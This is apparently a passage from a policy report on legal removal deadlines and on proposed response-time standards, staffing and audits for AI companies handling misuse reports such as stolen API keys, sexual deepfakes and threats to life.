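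| Respond to an apparent hacking attack | Pause the account | Waiting could cost several more victims |
| Cut off a whole business | Collect the evidence | Innocent end users would lose their product |
| Report a user to the police | Alert a reviewer at once | The decision depends on intent and is hard to undo |
| Decide a final appeal against a ban | Sort the appeals | Software may repeat its original mistake |

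Better models could move some of the middle cases up the table, especially those involving stolen keys, because the owner can quickly confirm what happened. Meta automates much of its other work, but it still has people handle reports to the police and final appeals over disabled accounts.

Automatic pauses also pile up while nobody is at work. Suppose software pauses ten accounts an hour and no reviewers work from 6 p.m. on Friday until 9 a.m. on Monday. By then 630 accounts are waiting. If the ten reviewers also get their usual 90 new cases an hour, they need 63 working hours to catch up. A company that automates pauses may therefore need more weekend staff than before, because an unreviewed pause, unlike an unread flag, harms innocent customers.

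Human review of every appeal looks feasible, even at Anthropic's rate of about 2,200 a day. If each reviewer handled ten an hour, 28 people could get through a day's appeals in an eight-hour shift, and a staff of about 39 could cover all seven days. If each appeal took half an hour, Anthropic would need about 190 people. Reviewing every ban for six minutes would take roughly 1,100.

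## What deadlines do laws set, and do they work?

When reviewers have a long queue, legal deadlines largely determine which cases they take first. Most deadlines cover particular kinds of content, such as intimate images or terrorist propaganda. None of the laws below requires an AI company to close a fraudster's account or revoke a hacker's API key within a fixed number of hours.

| Law | What starts the clock | Time allowed | Who must comply | Penalty |
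|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Take It Down Act, enforced since 19 May 2026 | A valid request about an intimate image shared without consent | 48 hours | Public services that are mainly forums for users' content, or that regularly carry such images | Up to $53,088 per violation |
| EU terrorist content regulation, since June 2022 | A removal order from a national authority | One hour | Services that store users' content and make it public in the EU | Up to 4% of global turnover for persistent failures |
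| Germany's Network Enforcement Act, 2018 to 2024 | A user's complaint | 24 hours for obviously illegal content, usually seven days for the rest | Social networks with at least two million users in Germany | Up to €50 million |
| India's IT Rules, since 20 February 2026 | A court order or government notice | Three hours | Intermediaries, such as social networks, web hosts and search engines | Loss of legal protection for users' content |
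| India's IT Rules, since 20 February 2026 | A complaint about nudity, impersonation or a morphed image | Two hours | The same | The same |
| EU Digital Services Act (DSA) | A notice of illegal content | "Timely", with no number | Services that store users' content | Up to 6% of global revenue |

India's limits used to be much longer. Companies had 36 hours to act after an order and 24 hours for the sexual and morphed images, according to Freshfields' *India targets deepfakes and AI-generated content* (2026).

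If a busy night leaves ten reviewers with 400 cases and together they close 100 an hour, they need four hours to clear the backlog, even if nothing new arrives. They would meet a 48-hour limit, but under a three-hour limit they would be late for the last 100 cases. Software that removes everything on request would always meet the deadline, but it would also remove a lot of legal content.

When a deadline starts matters as much as how long it is. The Take It Down Act gives platforms 48 hours to remove an image, but the clock starts only when they receive a valid request. According to Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026), a valid request needs a signature, enough information to find the image, a short statement that the image is non-consensual, and contact details. Suppose a woman reports a picture on Monday but forgets the link. The platform asks for it on Wednesday, and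 she sends it on Thursday. The platform can remove the picture on Saturday, five days after she first reported it, and truthfully say that it acted within 48 hours.

The platform must also make reasonable efforts to remove known identical copies within the same 48 hours, so she doesn't have to find every copy herself. Orrick notes that nobody has defined "reasonable efforts". A cropped version may not count as identical, so she might have to file another request for it.

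### Why France's court rejected a 24-hour rule

In May 2020, the French parliament passed the Avia law against online hate. It would have given platforms 24 hours from a user's notice to remove obviously illegal hate speech and some sexual content, and one hour from an order by the authorities to remove terrorist content or child abuse material.

The Constitutional Council struck down both deadlines in June 2020. The 24-hour rule would have made platforms assess every notice themselves, without a judge, even when the law was difficult or thousands of notices arrived at once. A platform could have faced a criminal fine of €250,000 for a single failure. The council concluded that platforms would remove whatever people reported, legal or not. It objected to the one-hour rule because the authorities alone decided what was illegal, and a platform couldn't get a ruling from a judge within the hour.

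In 2022, however, the council accepted a one-hour deadline when it upheld the French rules that put the EU's terrorist content regulation into effect. Under those rules, the authority has to give reasons for a removal order. The platform still has to remove the content first, but the content's author can challenge the order, and a court has to rule within 72 hours.

The Take It Down Act has some features that worried the French council. A company decides what to remove without a judge, pays for each violation, and is protected from claims if it removes lawful content in good faith. Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford, told Indicator, a publication on digital deception, that this creates a "shoot first, ask questions never" dynamic.

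Suppose a reviewer is 95% sure that an image is lawful. If the regulator fined every failure, leaving the image up would cost the company about $2,650 on average (5% of the $53,088 fine), while removing it would cost almost nothing. If the regulator fined only one failure in 1,000, the average cost of leaving it up would fall to $2.65, which is probably less than the cost of the review. Weak enforcement therefore reduces the pressure to remove lawful images, but also the pressure to remove abusive ones on time.

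### Do older deadlines work?

Companies appear to comply well with the EU's one-hour rule, but it applies to very few cases. The European Commission reported that authorities in six countries had issued at least 349 removal orders by the end of 2023, and that companies mostly acted quickly. That is about 18 orders a month across all services in the EU, whereas users send Facebook alone more than 100,000 notices a month. An authority has also already decided that the content is terrorist propaganda, so the company has little left to review and mainly needs someone on duty at all hours to receive the order.

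Germany's law relied on user complaints and dealt with far more of them. In the first half of 2018, people reported about 215,000 items to YouTube under the law. YouTube removed 27% of them, more than nine in ten of those within a day. Twitter acted on about 11% of roughly 265,000 complaints. These are the companies' own figures, and they don't show how many of the rejected complaints were justified.

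Facebook received only 1,704 complaints in the same period, largely because its form for reports under the law was hard to find. A platform can easily meet a deadline if few people manage to file the complaints that trigger it. In 2019, Germany's Federal Office of Justice fined the company €2 million for publishing incomplete figures on complaints.

In 2023, The Future of Free Speech, a think tank that opposes strict speech laws, looked for signs of over-removal by having lawyers assess comments that had disappeared from Facebook and YouTube. About 99% of the deleted comments in Germany were legal, as were about 95% in Sweden, which had no comparable deadline. Platforms everywhere delete spam and insults that break only their own rules, so most of these deletions probably had little to do with the German law.

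Some evidence also suggests that the German law reduced harm. Jiménez Durán, Müller and Schwarz compared German towns before and after the law took effect, and found that hate crimes against refugees fell more where the far right had a larger following on Facebook. The law introduced fines, complaint forms and public reports along with the deadlines, so the study can't show how much the 24-hour deadline contributed.

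### The first months of the Take It Down Act

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, enforces the 48-hour rule. Shortly before the rule took effect, the FTC (2026) reminded 15 companies of it, including Meta, Microsoft, TikTok and X, and then opened a website for complaints about platforms that miss the deadline. OpenAI and Anthropic were not among the 15, but the law may still apply to them.

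Indicator checked 16 apps and websites three times between 12 and 19 May. By the deadline, it found a way to report sexual deepfakes on all of them except Apple's App Store. Some forms were hard to find, and a few platforms required an account, which a victim may not have. Indicator tested only whether the forms existed and didn't send requests to time the removals.

In *Mapping the Burden*, Harlan, Jo and Crockett went through the reporting steps on seven large platforms and found the process confusing and distressing for victims. Most platforms leave a reported image visible while they review it, and some reporting tools hide the image only from the person who reported it. That person might reasonably think the platform had removed it.

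A proper test would repeat the experiment that Qiwei and colleagues ran on X in 2024, but nobody seems to have published such a test since May. The Act doesn't require platforms to publish how many requests they receive or how long removal takes. Techdirt's *Hey Platforms* urges them to add these figures to their transparency reports, which would also help outsiders see whether people misuse the process to remove lawful content.

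The FTC's first warnings went to smaller companies. On 20 May, the FTC (2026) wrote to 12 "nudify" services, which use AI to remove clothes from people in photos, because they appeared to have no process for removal requests. The letters weren't formal findings. Axios' *What's next for the nation's first AI deepfakes law* (2026) reported that advocates expected strong compliance to require court cases. In late September, the FTC was still inviting complaints through *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026), and it doesn't appear to have announced a lawsuit or fine over a missed deadline.

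Prosecutors have moved faster with the Act's criminal provisions, which took effect a year earlier. *Progress! Enforcement of the TAKE IT DOWN Act Gathers Momentum* (2026), by NCOSE, which campaigned for the law, reports a first conviction in April and the seizure of two websites that published sexual deepfakes. Seizing a website removes everything on it at once, but it depends on an investigation, and victims can't get a site seized by submitting a form.

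One study suggests the worst websites may ignore the law. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, studied three forums that host sexual deepfakes. They examined activity there after the House of Representatives passed the bill on 28 April 2025 and MrDeepfakes, a well-known deepfake site, shut down a week later. To estimate what would have happened otherwise, they combined activity in each forum's other pornographic sections into a forecast that matched the deepfake section before those events.

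Deepfake activity afterwards stayed at or above the forecast on all three forums, and the researchers found no evidence that any forum was removing content. They conclude that users mostly moved elsewhere. That is plausible, but better AI tools could also have made deepfakes grow faster than other pornography, and on one forum the rise began before the bill passed. The data end in September 2025, eight months before the 48-hour rule applied, so the study measures the effect of an approaching law, not of the deadline itself.

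### Which rules reach AI services?

Lawmakers wrote most of these rules for companies that publish what users upload. An AI company may show generated images in a public feed, send an answer to one person in a private chat, or return output to another business through an API. The table is one reading of the laws' definitions, and courts haven't yet applied most of them to AI services.

| Law | Public feed of generated images | Private chat | API |
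|---|---|---|---|
| Take It Down Act | Probably applies | Probably doesn't, for a general chatbot | May apply to the customer's website |
| EU terrorist content regulation | Applies if users share the content | Doesn't apply, because nothing is public | May apply to the customer's website |
| DSA rules on notices | Apply | Disputed for the model's answers | Apply mainly to the customer's website |
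| India's IT Rules | Apply | Require safeguards against unlawful images, video and audio | Unclear |

A public feed is the easiest case because people can see an image, link to it and report it. Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, is close to a public feed. Harlan and colleagues cite an estimate by the Center for Countering Digital Hate that Grok produced 3 million sexualised images within days of X adding an image-editing feature. If the people shown in 1% of those images had each filed a request, X would have had 30,000 requests to handle within 48 hours. Switching off the feature would have prevented new images without any requests.

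The Take It Down Act applies to a service that serves the public and either "primarily" provides a forum for users' content or regularly publishes, hosts or makes available non-consensual intimate images (definition quoted in the FTC's 2026 letter to the nudify services). ChatGPT and Claude are not mainly forums, their makers forbid such images, and a private chat has no public image to remove. A company's public gallery could come under the Act even if its chatbot doesn't, because the definition seems to apply service by service, according to the IAPP (2026), an association of privacy professionals.

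The letters to the nudify services suggest that the FTC is willing to apply the second half of the definition to AI tools. But the duty is to remove images that appear on the service, so a nudify site could delete a reported picture within 48 hours and immediately let the same user make another.

Minnesota has tried to ban the technology itself. xAI, the company behind Grok, sued in July to block the law as unconstitutional. Techdirt's *The Worst Person You Know Just Filed A Good First Amendment Lawsuit* (2026) argues that xAI has a good case because the law is badly drafted. The UK, South Korea and Australia have made it a crime to create such images, according to Harlan and colleagues, who also describe a British plan for a 48-hour removal deadline.

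India's rules regulate AI tools more than the American ones do. According to Freshfields, companies whose tools can create realistic synthetic images, video or audio must take reasonable technical measures to stop users from making unlawful content. The rule wouldn't cover a scam letter, because the definition of synthetic content excludes text.

The DSA's duty to handle notices applies to services that store information provided by users. A prompt or an uploaded photo clearly comes from the user, but the answer comes from the company's model, so lawyers can argue over whether the company is hosting the answer or producing its own content. If it is producing content, the company couldn't rely on the DSA's protection for hosts and might be directly liable for the answer. Shared conversations and custom chatbots fit the notice rules better because other people can open them.

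An API customer usually decides whether anyone else sees the output. If a customer's website publishes an illegal image, the removal notice goes to that website, and the AI company may never learn of it. The website can meet its deadline by deleting the image while its API key keeps working.

### What ChatGPT's designation changes

According to Pinsent Masons, the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026 and called it a "hybrid service" because it answers prompts partly by searching the web. The Digital Services Act's broad definition of a search engine includes services that return results "in any format", and those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU qualify as very large.

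The additional duties apply four months after OpenAI receives notice of the designation, about the start of January 2027. OpenAI will have to assess the systemic risks of ChatGPT, take measures to reduce them, pay for yearly independent audits, and give regulators data on request. The designation doesn't cover Claude or Gemini, and it doesn't classify OpenAI's API as a search engine.

It also doesn't set a new removal deadline. The closest provision is the article on reducing risks, which lists faster and better handling of notices as a measure a company may need to take. If OpenAI found in its risk assessment that slow responses were causing serious harm, the Commission could therefore press it to respond faster.

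The Irish Times' *ChatGPT faces tougher rules under EU online safety regime* reports that fines can reach 6% of global revenue. It also mentions a €550 million fine in July 2026 against AliExpress, an online marketplace, for not doing enough about illegal products. The Commission had opened that case more than two years earlier, in March 2024. The threat of a fine may make companies improve their systems, but it won't help with a case that needs action this week.

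### Telling the government about an incident

Laws on AI safety have deadlines too, but these concern how soon a company must inform an authority.

| Rule | What starts the clock | Deadline | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | The developer learns that its model was involved in a serious incident | 2 days for major disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | The EU's AI Office |
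| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | The provider learns of a serious incident linked to its system | 2 days for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement, 10 for a death, 15 for the rest | A national authority |
| California's SB 53, since January 2026 | The developer discovers a critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The state's Office of Emergency Services, or a suitable authority such as the police in the 24-hour case |
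| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | The developer determines that a safety incident has occurred | 72 hours | The state |

The code of practice is voluntary, but the AI Act itself requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The code sets specific deadlines for those reports. The separate reporting rule for high-risk systems covers uses such as hiring and medical devices. The EU has moved to postpone most of the high-risk rules until December 2027, which would in practice delay that reporting rule too.

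A company can meet any of these deadlines while the misuse continues. Suppose hackers use a model to shut down part of a power grid on Monday, and the developer learns of its model's role on Thursday. The code requires a first report by Saturday. If the developer reports on Friday but needs another week to find all the hackers' accounts, it has met the deadline even though the hackers kept their access for eleven days after the attack. A developer that bans the hackers within an hour of learning about them but forgets to send the report would be in breach.

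The code allows for this. The developer has to update its report at least every four weeks while an incident is unresolved, and submit a final report within 60 days after the incident is resolved. Early reports can still reduce harm, because an authority can warn other AI companies or potential victims. But none of the rules in the table sets a time limit for cutting off the user.

California and New York wouldn't require companies to report most of the misuse described so far. Under SB 53, critical safety incidents include stolen model weights that lead to injury, loss of control over a model, and harm from a "catastrophic risk" (more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage). Neither the invented dating profiles nor the Tumbler Ridge shooting meets that threshold.

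SB 53's 24-hour limit also applies only to critical safety incidents, so it wouldn't have covered the August threat against Anthropic's chief executive. A more relevant rule in the DSA requires a hosting service that learns of a suspected crime threatening someone's life to "promptly" inform the police or a court, but it doesn't set a limit in hours.

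## Which response standards could AI developers meet?

No law gives AI developers a general deadline for cutting off an abuser, so they would have to set their own. They could take some guidance from the older fields of cybersecurity, where teams have long experience of deciding quickly on poor information, and fake bank website removal, where outsiders have measured how fast the companies work.

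### What cybersecurity teams do

The National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US government agency, publishes the standard American guide to handling security incidents. When the previous edition appeared in 2012, incidents were fairly rare and a specialist team could usually resolve one in a day or two. In the current edition, *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management*, Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues (2025) write that recovery now often takes weeks or months.

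They advise against handling incidents in the order they arrive. Someone should first check that a report is real, then estimate how severe and urgent it is. Relevant factors include how far the attacker has got, who the attacker seems to be, and whether the organisation can undo the damage. Many security teams turn such estimates into severity levels. For example, a team might call the on-call engineer at 3 a.m. for a level 1 incident but leave a level 4 incident until Monday.

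The engineer then follows a playbook, a list of steps for a common kind of incident. At an AI company, the steps for a stolen API key might be to confirm who owns the key, pause it, save the logs, and look for other accounts the thief is using. Nelson and colleagues also want organisations to rehearse their procedures and decide in advance who may shut down a service. Otherwise an engineer responding at 3 a.m. may know what to do but spend two hours looking for someone who can approve it.

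The guide suggests letting software contain some incidents automatically, for example by quarantining malware, while staff can still act manually. It also suggests considering how long each measure should last. An emergency fix might have to be removed within hours, and a temporary one within two weeks. An AI company could put similar time limits on paused accounts, so that a forgotten case doesn't lock out an innocent customer for a month. If the account looked dangerous, the system should alert a manager when the limit expires and keep the account paused.

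Nelson and colleagues give no targets in hours, because the details of incident response change too often and differ too much between organisations. Their guide is useful for designing the process, but time targets have to come from another source.

### How fast fake bank websites come down

In phishing, fraudsters copy the website of a bank or shop to collect people's passwords. The impersonated company, or a firm it hires, asks the web host to remove the copy. *Examining the Impact of Website Take-down on Phishing* (Moore and Clayton, 2007) concluded that removal helped but wasn't fast enough to prevent all the harm.

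A year later, Moore and Clayton (2008), in *The Impact of Incentives on Notice and Take-down*, compared phishing with other kinds of illegal website.

| Type of website | Sites | Mean lifetime | Median lifetime | Who was seeking removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing on free web hosting, known to the impersonated company | 240 | 4 hours | 0 hours | The company |
| Fake escrow agents, which steal buyers' payments | 696 | 222 hours | 25 hours | Volunteers |
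| Fake employers recruiting people to launder money | 67 | 308 hours | 188 hours | Mostly volunteers, as a low priority |
| Child sexual abuse images | 2,585 | 719 hours | 288 hours | Hotlines and police, country by country |
| Illegal pharmacies | 82 | 1,371 hours | 1,405 hours | Apparently nobody |

The median of zero means most of the phishing sites were gone before the researchers could visit them. No law specified what a phishing notice had to contain, and the police and courts were rarely involved. By contrast, child abuse images were illegal almost everywhere and stayed up for a month on average. The British hotline passed foreign cases to the police or a hotline in the host's country and didn't contact the host directly.

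Moore and Clayton conclude that removal speed depends mainly on how much the people requesting removal have to lose. The kinds of website differ in other ways, so the table alone can't prove this. But the pharmacies lasted 14 times as long as phishing sites that used the same type of evasive hosting.

Web hosts also became faster with experience, responding slowly when phishers first used them and more quickly after a few cases. According to a post on the security blog Light Blue Touchpaper, phishers who keep changing hosts benefit from the inexperienced ones. Someone banned by a large AI company might benefit in the same way by moving to a new, less experienced one.

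Companies can also only complain about sites they know about. The impersonated company in the 2008 study missed 155 phishing sites on free hosting, and these lasted 115 hours on average, compared with 4 hours for the ones it knew about. CircleID (2008) reported related research by the same pair, who blamed slow removals on poor cooperation between security firms. Sites lasted about five days longer if the firm hired to remove them was unaware of them, and about two days longer if it learned of them late.

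These figures are old. In the more recent *Your Phishing Takedown Program Looks Active. But Is It Protecting Anyone?*, Netcraft, which sells takedown services, claims a median of 33 minutes for phishing. This is marketing, and it doesn't show how long the slowest cases take. Still, Netcraft says its system automatically escalates any request that stalls, and that method is worth copying.

A bank loses money while a phishing site is up, so it keeps complaining. The victim of an AI-written scam usually can't do that, and the AI company may lose very little by leaving the scammer's account open. Automatically escalating unresolved reports could partly replace the repeated complaints a bank would make.

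### Proposals for AI companies

*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) gives the most detailed plan for AI. It describes five ways to restrict a model after release: blocking certain users, limiting how often people can use it, removing features, forbidding some uses, and shutting the model down. The four stages of its process are preparation, monitoring, execution and recovery.

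Much of the plan concerns preparation. A company should decide beforehand what will trigger a restriction and who may order it. Software should act automatically when a person would be too slow. The company could also give several people the power to stop something, as Toyota did by letting any worker pull a cord to pause the production line. O'Brien and colleagues suggest a security team that typically works around the clock.

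They also want developers to include a right to restrict access in their contracts, and to agree on backup plans with customers whose work affects safety. An emergency service might keep its access while other customers lose theirs, or switch to an older model or human operators. This would make a company less reluctant to act quickly, because restricting access would harm fewer innocent people.

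O'Brien and colleagues wrote about catastrophic risks, and shutting down a whole model would be out of proportion to a single case of fraud. Their advice on what should trigger a response and who should have the authority to act also applies to ordinary misuse, but like the cybersecurity guide, it doesn't include a timetable.

*Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) covers when governments should coordinate. It lists a few types of incident that call for escalation before anyone has confirmed harm, including help with biological or nuclear weapons and the theft of a model's weights. A company could apply the same principle internally. For example, a reviewer who sees a threat to kill someone shouldn't need proof that the user owns a gun before calling a colleague at night.

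Some developers say they rehearse their response to emergencies. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes NVIDIA's commitment to regular drills for fast-moving emergencies and rates the company's escalation procedures at 75%.

Outsiders also need somewhere to send their reports. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined how 264 AI companies handle reports of security flaws and found that 36% had no public channel for them. Among the policies that mentioned AI flaws, 65% gave a timeline for responding, compared with 31% of the others. Companies evidently can promise response times, although some of the promised times were as long as 90 days.

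A flaw report describes a weakness in a product, while a misuse report describes someone exploiting it. The two overlap when a jailbreak spreads among fraudsters, but only three of the 11 policies that mentioned jailbreaks accepted reports about them. Google's explanation was that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session. That is reasonable if the concern is other users' data, but a jailbreak can also harm people outside the session, such as someone who receives a scam letter written with its help.

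In March 2025, six AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, signed an agreement through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, to share information about weaknesses in models, threats to them, and dangerous capabilities. The Forum's *Progress Update* says that the companies have exchanged jailbreaks and information about security weaknesses, and that the Forum plans to let other developers take part. The agreement probably doesn't cover an ordinary romance scam, even if the scammers use three companies' models.

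Experts consider this kind of work a good investment. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) consulted more than 20 leaders and specialists, who ranked information sharing second for importance and incident playbooks third for cost-effectiveness. Some of the paper's authors disclose that they work for companies that could profit from its recommendations.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) warns that a company able to receive reports may still lack the capacity to act on them. An unread tip shortens the company's detection time but doesn't end the misuse any sooner.

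### A possible standard

None of these proposals sets response times for the cases an AI company handles every day. The targets below are inferred from the evidence on harm, staffing and past performance, and no company has adopted them.

Response time starts when the company receives a notice or its own systems raise an alert. "First review" means the first check that can change what happens to the case, so an automatic thank-you message doesn't count. The company would have to meet each target in at least 95% of cases, including at night and on weekends.

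| Case | First review | Interim restriction | Final decision | Why this looks feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known abuse image | Seconds, by software | Seconds: block the image | 24 hours | A person has already judged the original |
| Key reported stolen by its owner | 15 minutes, by software | 15 minutes: pause the key | 24 hours | The owner wants the pause |
| Credible threat to life | 30 minutes, by a person | 30 minutes: stop any help with the attack | 4 hours | There are few enough cases to staff for |
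| Sexual deepfake | 1 hour, by software | 1 hour: hide the image | 24 hours | X has removed such images at about this speed |
| Suspected multi-account network | 24 hours, by a person | 48 hours: cap use or block harmful requests | 30 days | Anthropic has finished one such case within a month |

For a known abuse image, the final decision is whether to close the account and report the user. OpenAI makes about 700 reports of child abuse material a day. If a person spent six minutes on each, the work would take 70 hours a day, or nine reviewers working eight-hour shifts. Anthropic's 83 reports a day would take one reviewer about one eight-hour shift.

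An owner who can still log in can usually delete a stolen key without help. The response target matters more when the thief has changed the password. Software could then contact the owner through a second address recorded when the account was opened. Waiting until the next morning would be too slow, since attackers have gone from one stolen credential to control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. The last step is to decide whether the owner's account is safe to restore.

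Responding to threats to life requires people on duty at all hours. OpenAI refers a little over two users a day to the police. If every referral requires reviewing 50 alerts, and each takes 15 minutes, that makes about 100 alerts and 25 hours of work a day. Two reviewers on duty at all times could handle this, which would require at least ten employees working in shifts. The figure of 50 is a guess, but even if it were 100, the team would be small for a company of OpenAI's size.

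The final decision here is whether to call the police. In the August threat against Anthropic's chief executive, an immediate alert and a decision within four hours would have led to a call on Friday evening instead of Tuesday morning. The interim step is deliberately narrower than pausing the account, because a user in crisis may need to keep talking and later messages may show whether the danger is real.

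The deepfake target applies to images in the AI company's own gallery or behind its shared links. Software can check that the picture is sexual and the complaint is complete, then hide the picture from everyone until a person makes the final decision. The 24-hour limit for that decision is based on how X handled the copyright complaints in the 2024 experiment. The company should also pause image generation on the account, because the user could otherwise replace the picture within a minute.

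The thirty-day figure for networks is the least certain, since it rests largely on Anthropic's handling of the virus research platform. If a network is attacking computers, the company should pause it within an hour, because one group reached a new target about every three hours. Investigators who want to delay a restriction so that they can keep watching should need a senior manager's written approval, renewed every few days. Otherwise, companies could label every slow case an investigation.

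### Targets that are hard to game

A company that promises only a good median response time can neglect its worst cases and still keep the promise. Suppose it receives 1,000 reports a month and sets a median target of 24 hours. If reviewers close 600 easy reports after two hours and leave the other 400 for three weeks, the median is two hours, well within the target.

Handling those 400 within a day would cut the 95th percentile from three weeks to one day but leave the median unchanged. A manager judged on the median therefore has no reason to pay for the extra staff.

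Real data can look like this too. The median lifetime across all 395 phishing sites on free hosting in the 2008 study was zero hours, and the mean was 48 hours.

Publishing the 95th percentile alongside the median addresses most of this problem, but a company could still ignore 40 of its 1,000 reports for a year without changing either number. Those 40 might be all of its reports of threats to life. Companies should therefore publish separate figures for each kind of case, along with the age of their oldest open case.

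Measuring response time from receipt also prevents companies from hiding how long reports go unread. A company that measures from when someone opens the report can leave it unread for a week and then claim to have acted in an hour. Sometimes the person who complained forgets a link or takes days to answer a question. The company could publish that waiting time separately, as long as the total still includes it.

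The figures should also include cases without a takedown. Moore and Clayton found a mean lifetime of 562 hours for child abuse websites that eventually removed the images. Including the 54 sites that had never removed them, only 2% of the total, raised the mean to 719 hours. The company should give separate median and 95th percentile times for reports it rejects, because instant rejections can otherwise make slow removals look fast.

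A company could meet all of these targets by banning everyone it receives a complaint about. Publishing figures on reversed decisions makes this visible, especially if they cover both overturned bans and rejected reports that the company later accepted.

Finally, outside auditors should send trial reports without warning the staff who handle them. In a 2004 Dutch experiment that Moore and Clayton describe, researchers complained to ten internet providers about a text on their servers. Some providers lost the first complaint and acted only after a reminder. A company's own statistics would probably leave out any complaint it had lost.

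Auditors need many trial reports to test whether a company reliably meets its deadlines. A company that misses 10% of its deadlines would still have about a 12% chance of handling 20 out of 20 trial reports on time. With 60 trial reports, a company that misses 5% of its deadlines would have less than a 5% chance of handling them all on time.

Some trials need precautions. Auditors can't upload real abuse images, but they could add the code of a harmless picture to a test copy of the database. If auditors invented a threat to life, one senior employee would have to know about the test and stop the call to the police.

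### Objections and replies

Short deadlines can produce bad decisions. The Frontier Model Forum says incident reports become unreliable if a company has to submit them before it understands what happened. The proposed standard partly avoids this problem by setting the shortest deadlines for steps the company can undo, such as hiding a picture. A reviewer who needs longer for the final decision can take it. The company then counts the case as late, and the 5% allowance is meant for such cases.

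That reply is weaker for threats to life, because nobody can take back a call to the police. But the harm from waiting can be just as irreversible. A reviewer who is still unsure after four hours could ask the police to check their records before visiting anyone.

People will also send false reports to harm rivals or silence critics. In 2003, Oxford researchers posted part of John Stuart Mill's 19th-century book *On Liberty* and falsely told two web hosts that it was still in copyright. The British host removed it. The American host asked for a declaration under penalty of perjury, which the researchers weren't willing to make, so the text stayed up. In the Dutch experiment, seven of the ten providers removed a text that was also out of copyright, taking between three hours and three days. Neither test included an objection from the customer, so hosts may make fewer mistakes when a customer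 defends the material.

As the American host's request suggests, an AI company could ask for proof that suits the case, such as evidence that the reporter controls the account a stolen key belongs to, or a signed statement from the person shown in a deepfake. It should never cut off a whole business because of one unverified notice. Extra forms will put off some genuine victims, so the company should ask for as little proof as it can. Someone reporting a threat to life shouldn't have to prove anything, since a person will review the report within half an hour.

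Small firms can't afford ten people for one kind of alert, but most won't need a staffed desk. If a firm gets one urgent alert a week, five existing employees could take turns being on call. Nelson and colleagues also describe organisations that hire outside incident handlers or call them in when necessary. A firm that can't find five people could contract for shared night cover. The cheapest first step is to publish a reporting address that somebody checks. More than a third of the companies in the study by Piao and colleagues hadn't done this even for security flaws.

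A small firm with a dangerous model should still have to meet the targets for urgent cases, because otherwise abusers would have a good reason to look for the smallest provider.

Published targets may also help abusers plan. A fraudster who knows that a suspected network has 48 hours before any restriction could try to finish within that time. But fraudsters can already learn a good deal by opening accounts and timing the bans, and they would learn little more from half-yearly percentiles. The company can keep its detection thresholds secret. For networks, it could also give the exact targets only to its auditor and publish the share of cases in which it met them.

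O'Brien and colleagues point out that investigators may also need to work without the abuser noticing, and the approved delay allows for that. If victims are losing money or data in the meantime, the manager who approves the delay should have to explain why the investigation matters more than stopping the abuse that day.
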